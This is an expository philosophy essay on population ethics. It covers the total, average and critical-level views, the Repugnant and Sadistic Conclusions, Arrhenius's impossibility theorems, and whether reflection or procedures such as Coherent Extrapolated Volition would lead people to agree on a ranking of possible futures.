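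Many people would prefer ten happy people who are all different to ten who are all alike, and would care little more about a hundred identical copies of the universe than about one. An analogy with a single life may explain the preference. Two years at happiness 1 seem better than one year at 1.01, which suggests that welfare adds up. But if a pill erased a person's memory at the end of each year, adding up the years would seem less compelling, because the second year could simply repeat the first. How much this matters depends on what is repeated. An ice cream is about as enjoyable the second time, even if one has forgotten the first. The gain from seeing a great film again after forgetting it is more doubtful, and a musician would be horrified to learn that he had forgotten his song and written it again.

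The principle called Live Every Life Once turns the analogy into a rule. To compare two populations, a planner asks which one a self-interested person would choose if he had to live every life in it, one after another. The rule would give the total view if the value of a sequence of lives were always the sum of the values of its parts, but people don't value their own lives that way. Someone who has just read *Moby-Dick* would usually get more from *Oliver Twist* than from reading *Moby-Dick* again, so the principle favours a population whose members read different books. It can also favour sameness. Many people would rather spend a second decade with the same spouse than with a new one, and a planner who applied the same preference to religion would prefer a population that shares one tradition.

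On the Repugnant Conclusion, the principle probably gives an answer between those of the total and average views, since most people would give up some quality of life for a longer life, but not almost all of it. How close it is to either view depends on whose preferences the planner uses. Nobody has had to choose between sequences of billions of lives, so the principle replaces one extension beyond ordinary experience with another.

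A good objection to valuing variety is that it mainly pleases spectators. If a rescuer could save either eleven identical people or ten different ones, the eleven could point out that each of their lives is worth just as much to the person living it, and that there is one more of them. A possible reply is that people may have preferences about what the future looks like, as they do about art, without needing a deeper justification. If so, the number of acceptable extensions grows with the variety of people's tastes.

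Shared judgements also don't settle which beings count. Blackorby and colleagues discuss only humans, for simplicity, but note that their principles can cover other sentient animals, as the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wanted. Adding a thousand animals at welfare 0.1 each to A would raise its total from 100 to 200, above C's, while adding them at −0.1 each would lower it to 0. The beings of the far future might not even be human. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) counts any valuable successors of our species as "our descendants", a definition that leaves open what would make a successor valuable.

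Even two supporters of the total view who agree on all this might rank populations differently if one measures welfare by life satisfaction and the other by positive emotion. A reply to *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* suggests a worse possibility, using the example of a robot built to reduce the number of blue cells in a flat grid. The real world isn't made of grid cells, so it's unclear what the robot's goal means there. Similarly, someone who cares about the total amount of happiness might find out that no such quantity exists.

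How much these choices matter depends on how quickly value falls with distance from the best option. *No easy eutopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value of the best achievable ones. On this view, even a vast and advanced civilisation could fall far short. If it is correct, a future close to ideal on one account of welfare could be poor on another.

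### What fitting the evidence does not settle

Fitting the shared judgements does not make all these extensions equally believable. Scientists face the same situation whenever they draw a curve through a set of measurements. Infinitely many curves pass exactly through the points, including some that swing wildly between them, but a straight line that narrowly misses most of the points will often predict the next one better. Beckstead applies this literally to ethics, treating moral intuitions as the data and moral theories as the curves.

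He uses Bayes' rule to say how confident one should be in each theory. For two theories T₁ and T₂ and evidence E, the rule is:

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)]

The last fraction compares how well the theories predict the evidence. If they predict the shared judgements equally well, the fraction is 1, and the judgements don't change the odds between the theories. Those odds may already have been very uneven. For example, an invented view that ranks populations by S when n is even and by S − 5n when n is odd, with some rule for comparing the two kinds, would agree with every shared judgement, but hardly anyone would give it the same credence as the total view.

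According to Beckstead, the prior odds depend on background knowledge, standards such as simplicity, and plain hunches. Simplicity clearly counts against the odd-and-even view. It also counts against number-dampened views in general, because they need a whole function of n where critical-level views need a single number. Blackorby and colleagues also object that number-dampened views that move from the total view to the average view require someone to decide which populations count as small and which as large. They find it hard to imagine how to do this without looking up how many people the solar system or the universe could support, which would mix a question about what is possible into one about what is good.

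The total and average views are among the simplest, since neither has an adjustable number, but simplicity doesn't clearly favor either. The average view needs no zero point on the welfare scale, while the total view lets people ignore everyone whom a decision doesn't affect.

Beckstead argues that the more error one expects in the data, the more one should rely on priors, such as a preference for simplicity, and he expects a great deal of error in ethics. Past societies confidently accepted practices that now seem appalling, and psychologists have found many biases in judgement. Gathering more intuitions may not help if they all err in the same direction. He compares this to averaging many readings from a compass whose needle somebody has fixed near the wrong bearing, which brings one no closer to north. If the shared judgements may be wrong, a theory that contradicts a few of them could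 still be true, so more rankings are credible than just those that fit. Beckstead also doesn't say which priors it is rational to start from, so two reasonable people with different priors could share all their data and still end up with different extensions.

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers gives simplicity a smaller role. She worries about overfitting, which is adjusting a theory to match every judgement until it no longer predicts anything reliably. Her example is Immanuel Kant, who held that one must treat every person as an end, yet accepted the husband's superiority over his wife. Adding a clause about husbands would make the first principle fit the opinions of Kant's contemporaries, but would also make it worse. Even so, she would use simplicity only to break ties between theories that are equal in all other relevant respects, and she points out that in ethics it is hard to know which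 respects are relevant.

Powers also describes a difference between ethics and science. A forecaster who predicts clouds can look at the sky, but there is often no comparable way to check a moral theory's answer to a hard case. She adds that good moral theories will generally agree about easy cases and differ on hard ones, and that counting how many favour an answer would not show that it's right. This is a serious limitation for population ethics, because the shared judgements concern populations of a fixed size and the settlers need a verdict well outside that range, where the choice of curve matters most.

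Beckstead and Powers both treat moral inquiry as a search for something people can be wrong about, and Powers explicitly assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anybody thinks. A realist can regard simplicity as a sign of truth, as scientists do. A subjectivist seems to have less reason to do so. If ethics describes what people care about, it may be as complicated as people are, and a ranking's simplicity counts in its favour only if people also care about simplicity.

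Further intuitions about creating people are more useful, because each one is a data point outside the old range. If someone thinks that B is better than A, that A is better than C, and that the critical level c is the same for every population, she must accept a c between about 0.86 and 2.5. A few more comparisons would narrow that interval. But the surveys found people divided on comparisons like these, and the judgements they do share don't require the critical level to be the same for every population.

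## Whether further principles single out one ranking

Independence, which many philosophers call separability, would require the critical level to be the same for every population. Under this principle, people who exist and fare the same under every option make no difference to which option is better. The colonists near a distant star could appeal to it to rank their own plans without asking about Earth. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, also applies it to the past, holding that someone deciding which future people to create shouldn't have to learn how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

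Independence narrows the possible rankings. Suppose that adding one person at welfare c to some population leaves it exactly as good as before. The existing members are unaffected, so independence lets us replace them with any others, and adding someone at c must be neutral for every population. Now let X have n people and total welfare S, and let Y have more people, n′, and total welfare S′. Adding n′ − n people at c makes X as large as Y without changing its value, so X is better if S + (n′ − n)c > S′, or equivalently, if S − cn > S′ − cn′. This is the critical-level formula. If the shared judgements give extra weight to the worst off, we replace each person's welfare w with a transformed value f(w), and the value of a population becomes the sum of f(w) − f(c) over its members.

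The proof assumes that an exactly neutral level exists and that welfare is an ordinary number. On some views described below, one of these assumptions is false.

Independence excludes the average view and every number-dampened view except the total view. It also excludes the formula that penalised duplicate lives, since whether a new life is a duplicate may depend on who lives in another galaxy. A person who values variety therefore has a reason to reject independence, and so do some egalitarians. In an example from Thomas, everyone in one group has welfare a and everyone in another has welfare b, so neither group contains any inequality. Adding the same bystanders, all at b, to each group makes the first unequal but not the second. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself may want the bystanders to affect how the two groups are ranked.

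### The cost of each critical level

Independence does not fix the value of c. If c is zero, we get the total view, which implies the Repugnant Conclusion. If c is positive, we get what Greaves and others call the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people whose lives are bad for them is sometimes better than adding people whose lives are good for them. For example, if c is 2, adding one life at −10 changes the value by −12, while adding 100 lives at 1 changes it by −100, so adding the one bad life is better. The average view also implies the Sadistic Conclusion. If we start with ten people at 10, adding one life at −10 lowers the average to about 8.2, while adding 100 lives at 1 lowers it to about 1.8.

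With c still at 2, ten people at −100 have a value of −1,020, and 11,000 people at 1.9 have a value of −1,100. The second population, in which everyone has a life worth living, is then worse than the first, in which everyone suffers terribly. Tarsney and Thomas (2022) mention in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that this result, the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, is arguably a greater drawback than the Repugnant Conclusion.

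A positive c also allows a close relative of the Repugnant Conclusion. When c is 2, ten people at 100 have a value of 980, but 100,000 people at 2.01 have a value of 1,000. Greaves describes a dilemma in choosing c. If c is low, lives just above it are hardly better than lives barely worth living. If c is high, those lives may be quite good, but adding a wider range of lives, including better ones, then counts as a loss, which makes the Sadistic Conclusion harder to accept.

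A negative c also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. With c at −2, adding 100 lives at −1 raises the value by 100, while adding one life at 10 raises it by only 12. So zero is the only critical level that avoids the conclusion. Given the assumptions of the proof, anyone who ranks fixed populations by total welfare, accepts independence and rejects the Sadistic Conclusion is left with one ranking, the total view.

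Many people reject the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion. *Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel 2022) also discusses a negative counterpart: for any number of horrible lives, some larger number of lives very nearly worth living would be worse. On the total view, a billion people with welfare −100 are better than 11 trillion with welfare −0.01.

### An argument that does not need independence

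Giving up independence would not be enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Consider three populations. A has 10 people at welfare 10. A+ has the same 10 people at 11, plus another 990 at 1. Z has 1,000 people, all at 1.2.

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. Arrhenius calls this premise Dominance Addition. Anyone who rejects it must accept that an outcome can fail to be better even when everyone who would have existed anyway gains and everyone else has a good life.

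Z seems better than A+ because the two populations are the same size, Z is perfectly equal, and Z's total welfare is 1,200 rather than 1,100. Greaves calls the premise behind this judgment Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. Someone who rejects it must sometimes prefer an unequal distribution to an equal one with more welfare. Utilitarians are indifferent to inequality as such, but hardly anyone thinks it is good.

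Transitivity means that if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. Without transitivity, the ranking can be circular, and in some sets of options every option is worse than another option in the same set.

The remaining premise is that Z is not better than A. Lives at 1.2 may not seem bad enough to make this convincing, so suppose that A+ contains a million extra people at 0.01 instead of 990 at 1. Its total is then 10,110, and a population of the same size with everyone at 0.011 has a slightly larger total of about 11,000. For any A, we can bring the final level as close to zero as we like by adding enough extra people. Anyone who accepts the other three premises in general must therefore accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

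The table shows how four views respond. Under Geometrism, which favours the best off, each person's weight is the next better-off person's weight divided by 1.1.

| View | A | A+ | Z | Premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 1,100 | 1,200 | Z is not better than A |
| Average | 10 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Dominance Addition |
| Critical level of 2 | 80 | −900 | −800 | Dominance Addition |
| Geometrism | 67.6 | 78.6 | 13.2 | Non-Anti-Egalitarianism |

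The person-affecting view that adds up people's shortfalls from the best lives they could have had, and prefers the outcome with the smallest sum, gives up transitivity or something close to it. Between A and A+, the shortfalls are 10 and 0, so A+ is better. Between A+ and Z, if the same 1,000 people exist in both, they are 198 and 98, so Z is better. Between A and Z, they are 0 and 88, so A is better. If all three outcomes are available, the shortfalls are 10, 198 and 98, so A is best, although A+ would be better than A if Z were impossible. Some philosophers consider this dependence on the available outcomes a virtue. Greaves objects that such a view can count against creating someone with an excellent life merely because that person could have had an even better one.

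The problem remains when the question is what people ought to do instead of what is better. Greaves reports that Arrhenius has proved similar results with "ought to choose rather than" in place of "is better than".

### Arrhenius's first theorem

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has developed six impossibility theorems with more carefully weakened premises. Several replace Dominance Addition with a condition against the Sadistic Conclusion, so rejecting Dominance Addition doesn't escape them all. Thomas gives a simplified version of the first theorem. He calls a welfare level blissful if lives at that level are happy and fulfilling, and drab if they are barely worth living. A population axiology is a transitive ranking of all finite populations, which may leave some pairs unranked. On any single standard of what counts as a small difference, no population axiology satisfies all of these conditions:

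- **Small Steps:** any blissful level can be reduced to any lower drab level in a finite sequence of small steps.
- **Quantity Condition:** if a and b are positive welfare levels and b is lower than a by a small difference, then for any population at level a there is a larger, better population at level b.
- **Avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion:** for at least one population at a blissful level, no population at a drab level is better.

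The proof applies the Quantity Condition repeatedly. Suppose that lives at welfare level 100 are blissful and lives at level 1 are drab, that a drop of one level counts as small, and that doubling the population always makes up for the drop. Then 20 people at level 99 are better than ten at level 100, 40 at level 98 are better than 20 at level 99, and so on. After 99 steps, the population has about 6 × 10³⁰ people at level 1, and by transitivity it is better than the original ten.

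Thomas suspects that the Quantity Condition seems plausible because people confuse it with a weaker one. Under the weaker condition, greater numbers can make up for a sufficiently small loss at each level, but how small may depend on the level. That doesn't support the proof. If the acceptable losses starting from 100 were 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on, the level would never fall to 50.

He also questions Small Steps. Suppose that welfare has two components, which he nicknames love and money, and that any amount of love outweighs any amount of money. A drab life has a little money and no love, and a blissful life has some love. To compare populations, we add up love and money separately and compare love first. No number of drab lives outweighs a single blissful one, because their total love is zero. Taking away money one unit at a time never turns a blissful life into a drab one, so if only such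 steps count as small, Small Steps is false. Thomas doesn't defend this view, but uses it to show that four of the six theorems fail without Small Steps. The other two depend on an egalitarian condition that he thinks doesn't capture what egalitarians care about. He grants that all six show how hard it is to construct a satisfactory ranking.

### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The simplest reply is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives. According to Greaves, every existing impossibility theorem has a premise that denies the Repugnant Conclusion or one of these relatives, and the total view satisfies all the other premises. This reply therefore answers all the theorems.

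Budolfson and Spears's *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (2022) collects several arguments for accepting that conclusion. One is that intuitions about billions of lives are unreliable, because nobody can picture such numbers. Another, for which it cites Zuber and colleagues' 2021 paper among others, is that plausible principles for choosing under risk favour additive views like the total view. Some defenders add that people underestimate how good a life barely worth living is, and that the lives of affluent Westerners may be only slightly above zero. Nebel objects that this makes the conclusion's negative counterpart worse, because enough lives only slightly worse than those of affluent Westerners could then be worse than billions of people being tortured all their lives.

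Budolfson and Spears argue that rejecting the total view doesn't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose a million people at 0 exist whatever we do. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about 0.001, while adding a million people at 1 raises it to 0.5, so the average view also prefers adding many people with poor lives to adding a few with excellent ones. Budolfson and Spears prove that a wide range of views has this consequence for some unaffected population, and conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion is not a reason to reject any of them.

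This considerably weakens the case for the average view but is less effective against critical-level views. With c at 2, people at 1 always lower the value and people at 100 always raise it, whoever else exists. They concede in a footnote to their chapter that the result covers critical-level views only if one moves the zero of the welfare scale to the critical level. Their further result about an extended version of the conclusion does cover these views, but that version differs from the conclusion Parfit found repugnant. Even if every view had some repugnant consequence, a person could still find one much worse than another.

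### Rankings with gaps

Another way to avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions is to use a range of critical levels instead of a single one. One population is then better than another only if its S − cn is higher for every c in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 2, adding someone at 1 makes a population neither better nor worse, but doesn't leave it exactly as good either. A vast population at 1 is not better than a small one at 100, because its S − cn is lower when c is 2. Adding one life at −10 is not better than adding 100 lives at 1, because it gives a lower S − cn when c is 0.

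The approach avoids these conclusions partly by leaving some outcomes unranked. It doesn't imply that the small population at 100 is better than the vast one at 1, or that the 100 good lives are a better addition than the miserable one. In the argument from A to Z, it leaves A and A+ unranked, so it doesn't satisfy Dominance Addition. It can also fail to rank an outcome as worse when existing people only lose. If one person loses half a unit of welfare and a new person comes to exist at 1, the change in value is +0.5 when c is 0 and −1.5 when c is 2, so the approach doesn't rank the outcome as worse, even though one existing person lost and none gained.

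For the settlers, a range from 0 to 5 makes Few better than Empty but leaves Many unranked against both. Someone also has to choose the ends of the range, and the shared judgements give no more guidance on that than they gave on c. Allowing ranges therefore increases the number of rankings that fit.

Another reply to arguments with long chains of small steps appeals to vagueness. If excellent lives differ in kind from lives barely worth living, there seems to be a point on the way down from 100 to 1 where no increase in numbers makes up for the next small loss. It would be odd if that point fell exactly between 63 and 62, but just as odd as removing one particular grain and turning a heap of sand into something that isn't a heap. Few people conclude from this that there are no heaps. Thomas argues that certain impossibility theorems have little more force than the puzzle about heaps. If the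 boundary is vague, there may be no pair of neighbouring levels at which the Quantity Condition definitely fails.

Vagueness alone helps less against the argument from A to Z, which has only two comparisons before the conclusion. Someone who believes in love and money can answer that argument by saying that the figures describe the case wrongly. If the original ten people have love and the lives in Z have only money, Z does not contain more total welfare than A+.

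Thomas is pessimistic about the remaining theories, and he attacks one that Parfit proposed late in life. Parfit thought that every life worth living adds value that doesn't diminish with numbers, but that many excellent lives are better than any number of much worse ones. Thomas compares a certainty of many mediocre lives with a gamble that almost always yields a tenth as many, but has a small chance of yielding excellent lives instead. If that chance is tiny, say one in a trillion trillion, the certainty seems better. But then the excellent lives are only finitely many times more valuable than the extra mediocre ones, so enough mediocre lives would outweigh them, contrary to Parfit's view.

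Nebel divides welfare into an important component and a trivial one. He leaves open what belongs to each, but the important one might include friendship and knowledge, and the trivial one mild pleasures. He holds that some number of excellent lives outweighs any number of mediocre ones, but denies that a single excellent life does. He shows that independence, transitivity and completeness together rule out this position. If a million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life, then by repeated addition two million are at least as good as two, and 10¹⁶ are at least as good as ten billion. Nebel therefore gives up completeness and allows gaps in the ranking.

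His rule uses two thresholds, Δ for the important component and δ for the trivial one. A population is better if its important total is higher by more than Δ, whatever its trivial total. If its lead is smaller, it is better only if its trivial total is no lower, or is lower by so little that the ratio of the important gain to the trivial loss exceeds Δ/δ. For example, suppose Δ is 10 and δ is 1,000. An important lead of 12 outweighs any trivial loss. A lead of 5 outweighs a trivial loss of less than 500, but if the loss is 500 or more, neither population is better.

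Nebel's solution looks like the total view without the Repugnant Conclusion, but it depends on a theory of what makes life good. As Nebel admits, a hedonist who thinks all pleasures are of one kind cannot adopt it. It also has the awkward implication that it is never wrong to take a chance of an important gain, however small the chance and however many people would lose a trivial benefit. Budolfson and Spears object that on views that rank one kind of welfare strictly above another, an extra minute of opera for one person can outweigh lifelong severe intestinal pain for everybody else. Nebel's threshold avoids this result for one minute of opera, but not for a gain larger than Δ, unless severe pain counts as an important loss. Nebel has since developed "serious doubts" that two outcomes can be incommensurable at all, which would undermine both his solution and critical ranges.

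### Average welfare in a large world

The average view violates independence, but it nearly satisfies it in a large enough world. Suppose that N people with mean welfare m exist whatever the settlers do. Adding n people at w changes the overall average by n(w − m)/(N + n), which is about n(w − m)/N when N is much larger than n. Since N is the same for every option, the average view ranks the options approximately by n(w − m), which is how a critical-level view with c = m ranks them.

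Tarsney and Thomas prove this and calculate how large N has to be. Let V(X) and V(Y) be the values of two options when c is m, and let x and y be the numbers of people they add. If V(X) is greater than V(Y), the average view also prefers X once

N > [xV(Y) − yV(X)] / [V(X) − V(Y)].

If m is 0, V is 200 billion for Many and 100 billion for Few, and the threshold is 98 billion unaffected people. The average view favours Few below this threshold, but above it favours Many, as the total view does.

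The real number is probably far above 98 billion. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, a small minority of the animals that may have had welfare. Tarsney and Thomas assume, conservatively, that 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. Weighting each animal by its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons reduces the figure to about 2 × 10¹³, still thousands of times the present human population. If small animals dominate, m is probably close to zero, perhaps slightly below. If advanced alien civilisations dominate, m is unknown.

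A defender of the average view could refuse to count anyone whom a choice can't affect, such as the dead and distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas reply with a case of two planners who both average welfare only over people in their own future. The earlier planner can create a person with welfare 0, who will be dead before the later planner chooses, or a person at −1, who will still be alive. The later planner will then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If the person at 0 was created, the later planner creates the one at 6. If the person at −1 was created, the later planner creates the three at 5, because that gives an average of 3.5 rather than 2.5. The earlier planner foresees this and creates the person at −1, since the average will then be 3.5 instead of 3. Both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5 to this outcome.

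Many other views converge in a similar way. Number-dampened views whose numerical factor levels off also approach a critical-level view with c equal to m, although there is no general figure for how many unaffected people this takes. Several egalitarian views approach a sum of transformed welfare. One exception is a view that gives each person less weight than the next worse-off person, with weights shrinking towards zero. In a large world, this view can imply that adding one life slightly below the best existing level is so bad that no number of even better lives could make up for it.

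The effect on practical decisions can be large. Tarsney and Thomas compare raising the average welfare of 10 billion living people from 1 to 1.5 with raising the chance, initially 50 per cent, that 10¹⁷ future people will exist with an average welfare of 2. They assume that a supporter of the average view maximises expected average welfare. If nobody else has ever existed, that chance has to rise by 25 percentage points to match the benefit to the living. With 10¹³ unaffected people at welfare 0, it has to rise by about 0.0125 percentage points, and with 10²⁰, by only about 0.0000025 percentage points, almost exactly the same as on the total view.

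But this removes much less disagreement than it may seem to. The average view comes to agree only with the critical-level view whose c equals m, and critical-level views still disagree among themselves. If m is 0, a settler with a critical level of 5 prefers Few to Many, while settlers who hold the total and average views prefer Many. If m is 3, the average view ranks Many below both Few and Empty. The disagreement about values thus becomes partly a disagreement about the welfare of animals and aliens, which may be harder to settle. The approximation also requires the unaffected people to outnumber the people the choice creates, which is uncertain if the settlers plan to fill many galaxies. And the average and total views remain different rankings of all possible populations, however often they agree in practice.

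The average view also keeps its disadvantages. If m is −1, adding people with welfare of −0.5 improves the average, and adding enough of them improves it more than adding a few excellent lives would. Tarsney and Thomas also describe a way to exploit the view. Suppose everyone in the Milky Way held the average view and everyone in the Andromeda Galaxy held the total view. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and send proof of their existence. This would push m close to zero, so the inhabitants of the Milky Way would act as the total view recommends. The inhabitants of the Milky Way couldn't do the same to the Andromedans, because nothing that happens in the Milky Way changes what the total view recommends in Andromeda.

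### Agreement about present policy

Some economists and philosophers think policymakers don't need to choose a ranking. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* (2020), Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears argue that all the main views may support the same response to climate change. Warming probably lowers both average welfare and the number of future people, which is a reason to oppose it on both the average and total views. Politics also limits how fast governments can cut emissions. If every view supports cutting them as fast as is politically possible, disagreement about the ideal speed doesn't affect policy.

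Budolfson and Spears cite calculations of the best carbon tax on the average and total views. On both views, the calculations support stronger action than governments are taking. They also point out that population policy could contribute little in time. Even if birth and death rates had moved immediately to replacement levels, the world would have about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion, and emissions would be only about 10 per cent lower.

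They also argue that the average and total views agree more than people expect about whether a larger future population is desirable. Both views count everyone who ever lives. If future people are better off than past people, adding more of them raises the average, even if the increase makes each of them slightly worse off. This argument depends on welfare continuing to rise, and on whose past welfare counts.

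Where the views might still disagree, Budolfson and Spears recommend testing a policy against a family of rankings. In each ranking, a population with n people and average welfare u has value (u − c)nᵅ, where α runs from 0 for the average view to 1 for the total view. A policy that ranks best for every reasonable c and α is safe to adopt. Their example is complete decarbonisation by 2150.

The settlers' choice fails this test. With c at 0, and counting only the people in the galaxy, Few is better than Many when α is below about 0.85 and worse when α is above it. Changing c can also reverse the order. The views agree on climate policy because the same measures protect both the number of future people and their welfare. Few and Many each offer more of one and less of the other, and the limits on what governments can do this century don't apply to settlers with a galaxy and millions of years.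 The views would still agree on some decisions on a cosmic scale, such as whether to prevent a disaster that would make the galaxy's inhabitants both fewer and more miserable, but they wouldn't agree on how many inhabitants there should be.

Arrhenius and colleagues also prove that a ranking can satisfy all the conditions in the impossibility theorems if each condition is restricted to a limited range of populations. That may be enough for climate policy. The range open to the settlers is also finite, but vastly larger. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are reachable from Earth. Conditions that can all be satisfied for populations of a few billion may conflict over the settlers' range.

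### Inconsistent principles and equally good rankings

The impossibility theorems show that no extension satisfies every principle on a list. People sometimes take this as support for the plurality claim, but it doesn't follow that the extensions are equally good, because one failure can be much more serious than another. For example, the total view and the invented view that subtracts 5 for each person only when the population is odd both break at least one principle on any such list, yet nobody would consider the two equally good.

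Counting the principles each view violates doesn't single out one ranking either. The total view violates only the last of these four: independence, Dominance Addition, the denial of the Sadistic Conclusion and the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion. A critical-level view with a positive c violates two, and the average view violates three. But a different list of principles would give different counts, and a person may be more certain that the Repugnant Conclusion is false than that the other three principles are all true.

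Getting from the theorems to the plurality claim requires a further premise about how much each principle matters. If everyone, after weighing the principles, were least attached to denying the Repugnant Conclusion, the theorems would help to single out the total view. There is little sign of this in the surveys. Caviola and colleagues' participants tended to think that adding modestly good lives to a very happy civilisation made things worse, which suggests that many would give up something like Dominance Addition first, though others disagreed.

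## Whether reflection would single out one ranking

Surveys record the judgements about populations that people make after a few minutes' thought. Settlers who would give up different principles today might agree if they knew more and had longer to think. Idealisation is the attempt to work out what someone would value under those conditions. If everyone's idealised values contained the same ranking, it would matter much less that many extensions fit people's present judgements.

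### Reasons to expect a single answer

Moral realism gives a good reason to expect a single ranking. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anybody thinks, settlers who disagree about Few and Many can't both be right, and careful inquiry might show who is wrong. Some realists count moral facts among the natural facts. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes the non-naturalist version, which holds that true moral judgements require facts beyond those about the natural world, and that such facts exist. In one survey of professional philosophers, about 56 per cent favoured realism and 28 per cent favoured anti-realism. If realism is true, many extensions still fit the shared judgements, but at most one of them is correct.

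Much disagreement may also come from mistakes about ordinary facts. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. The survey participants who worried about overcrowding may have made a similar mistake. Other disagreements come from errors in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Ethical problems may also be too hard for human brains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect future AI systems to reason about ethics better than any human can.

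*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* describes how reality could reduce the number of views that survive. A moral endpoint is a position from which no further progress is possible by its own standards. Some positions fail when people act on them, which is why even China's government has advised Cuba's to adopt market reforms. Others fail because their parts don't fit together. For example, the Confucian philosopher Mencius held that people are fundamentally good, and Xunzi that they are bad. It is coherent either to think people are bad and want rites to improve them, or to think they are good and do without rites. The other two combinations are supposed to be unstable, though one reader replied that they don't seem very incoherent.

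If pressures like these settled enough questions, the remaining differences might be as trivial as the colours of a flag. But it is hard to see how they could settle population size. A bad farming policy causes food shortages, which show that something is wrong. If settlers chose Many when Few was better, there would be no such sign, because the inhabitants would have lives worth living and nobody would notice that the superb lives were missing. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* ends with the guess that there are at least two endpoints, since a coherent wish to minimise suffering could lead to an empty universe and another coherent view to one full of flourishing life.

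Some realists think that goodness is a property people encounter directly in experience. If having a wonderful experience tended to make people believe it was good, very different beings might come to agree about which experiences are best. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this idea but advise against being confident in it. The idea would help more with choosing a theory of welfare than with comparing populations of different sizes, because no single person's experience could show whether one life at welfare level 100 is better than sixty lives at level 2.

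Past moral progress is a weaker reason for hope. Many societies have turned against slavery and towards democracy in the last few centuries, and whatever caused this might continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that people with modern values will see a trend towards modern values as progress. A supporter of the total view might even see decline. If the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the United States would now have over a billion people, so on that view the move to smaller families has arguably been an enormous loss. Past reforms also relied on mistreated groups protesting and organising. People who never exist can't do either, so disputes over Few, Many and Empty would lack this source of progress.

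Agreement could also arise without anyone finding the truth. People who care about the distant future may save more, and altruists may choose to have more children, so their values could spread even if nobody changed their mind. Supporters of large populations might come to outnumber everyone else in this way. A ranking that favoured small populations would then tend to die out even if it were correct.

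### A procedure for combining idealised wishes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) sets out a procedure for idealising the wishes of all humanity at once. Yudkowsky intended it as the initial goal of a superintelligent AI, which would carry it out, but it is also a fairly detailed account of what agreement after reflection would involve.

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. Harder questions require extrapolating the volition, which means predicting what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more like the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is protecting others. If his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies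 killing, then his volition does not include the killing. The procedure also models how people would influence one another if they had "grown up farther together", since nobody forms values in isolation.

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how much to trust the result. Spread is high when the prediction is uncertain or depends on chance. Muddle is high when the wishes contradict themselves, as when someone would want a banana only if he didn't get one. Distance is high when the person could not understand the result without a long education, or at all.

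Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few people strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than steering humanity towards a narrow range of futures. For example, if our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that may be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes but not to make everyone eat them.

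Suppose that after extrapolation 45 per cent of people firmly favoured Many, 35 per cent Few and 20 per cent Empty, while nearly everyone opposed filling the galaxy with miserable lives. The procedure would rule out the miserable lives but probably not choose among the three plans. Yudkowsky wants it to leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable, and to stop safely if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. Leaving the options open would avoid filling the galaxy with the wrong population, but would keep it empty in the meantime.

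The procedure therefore tests whether people would agree rather than assuming that they would, though nobody has run the test or knows how to. If some moral argument would convince every human who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolation should find it, but Yudkowsky thinks it "quite unlikely" that such a grand unifying theory exists. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the proposal's main problems, which include the great difficulty of carrying it out and the possibility that human values don't converge.

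The outcome might also depend on who sets the procedure up. Yudkowsky wanted the first version to work out what procedure humanity would prefer and then replace itself. He allowed that different reasonable starting versions might all lead to the same final procedure, or might lead to different ones. Within two days of writing the essay, he had changed his mind about the rules for coherence, which determine what counts as agreement, because a requirement to compromise could make it too hard to adopt better rules later.

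### The argument against convergence

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in the Forethought essay that agreement is unlikely even under good conditions. Their high standard requires most people with power to reach the correct view of what makes a future good, and to be significantly motivated to bring such a future about, whatever it turns out to contain. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would still do so after learning that something else was better, lacks this motivation. But a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought even a global dictator would probably meet the standard in the right conditions.

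People with different final goals now agree that goods such as health and wealth are useful, but this agreement may end once technology lets them pursue those goals more directly. Someone who thinks welfare consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of satisfied preferences both want to cure diseases now. With enough power, the first might design lives of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences to satisfy, which the second might find nearly worthless.

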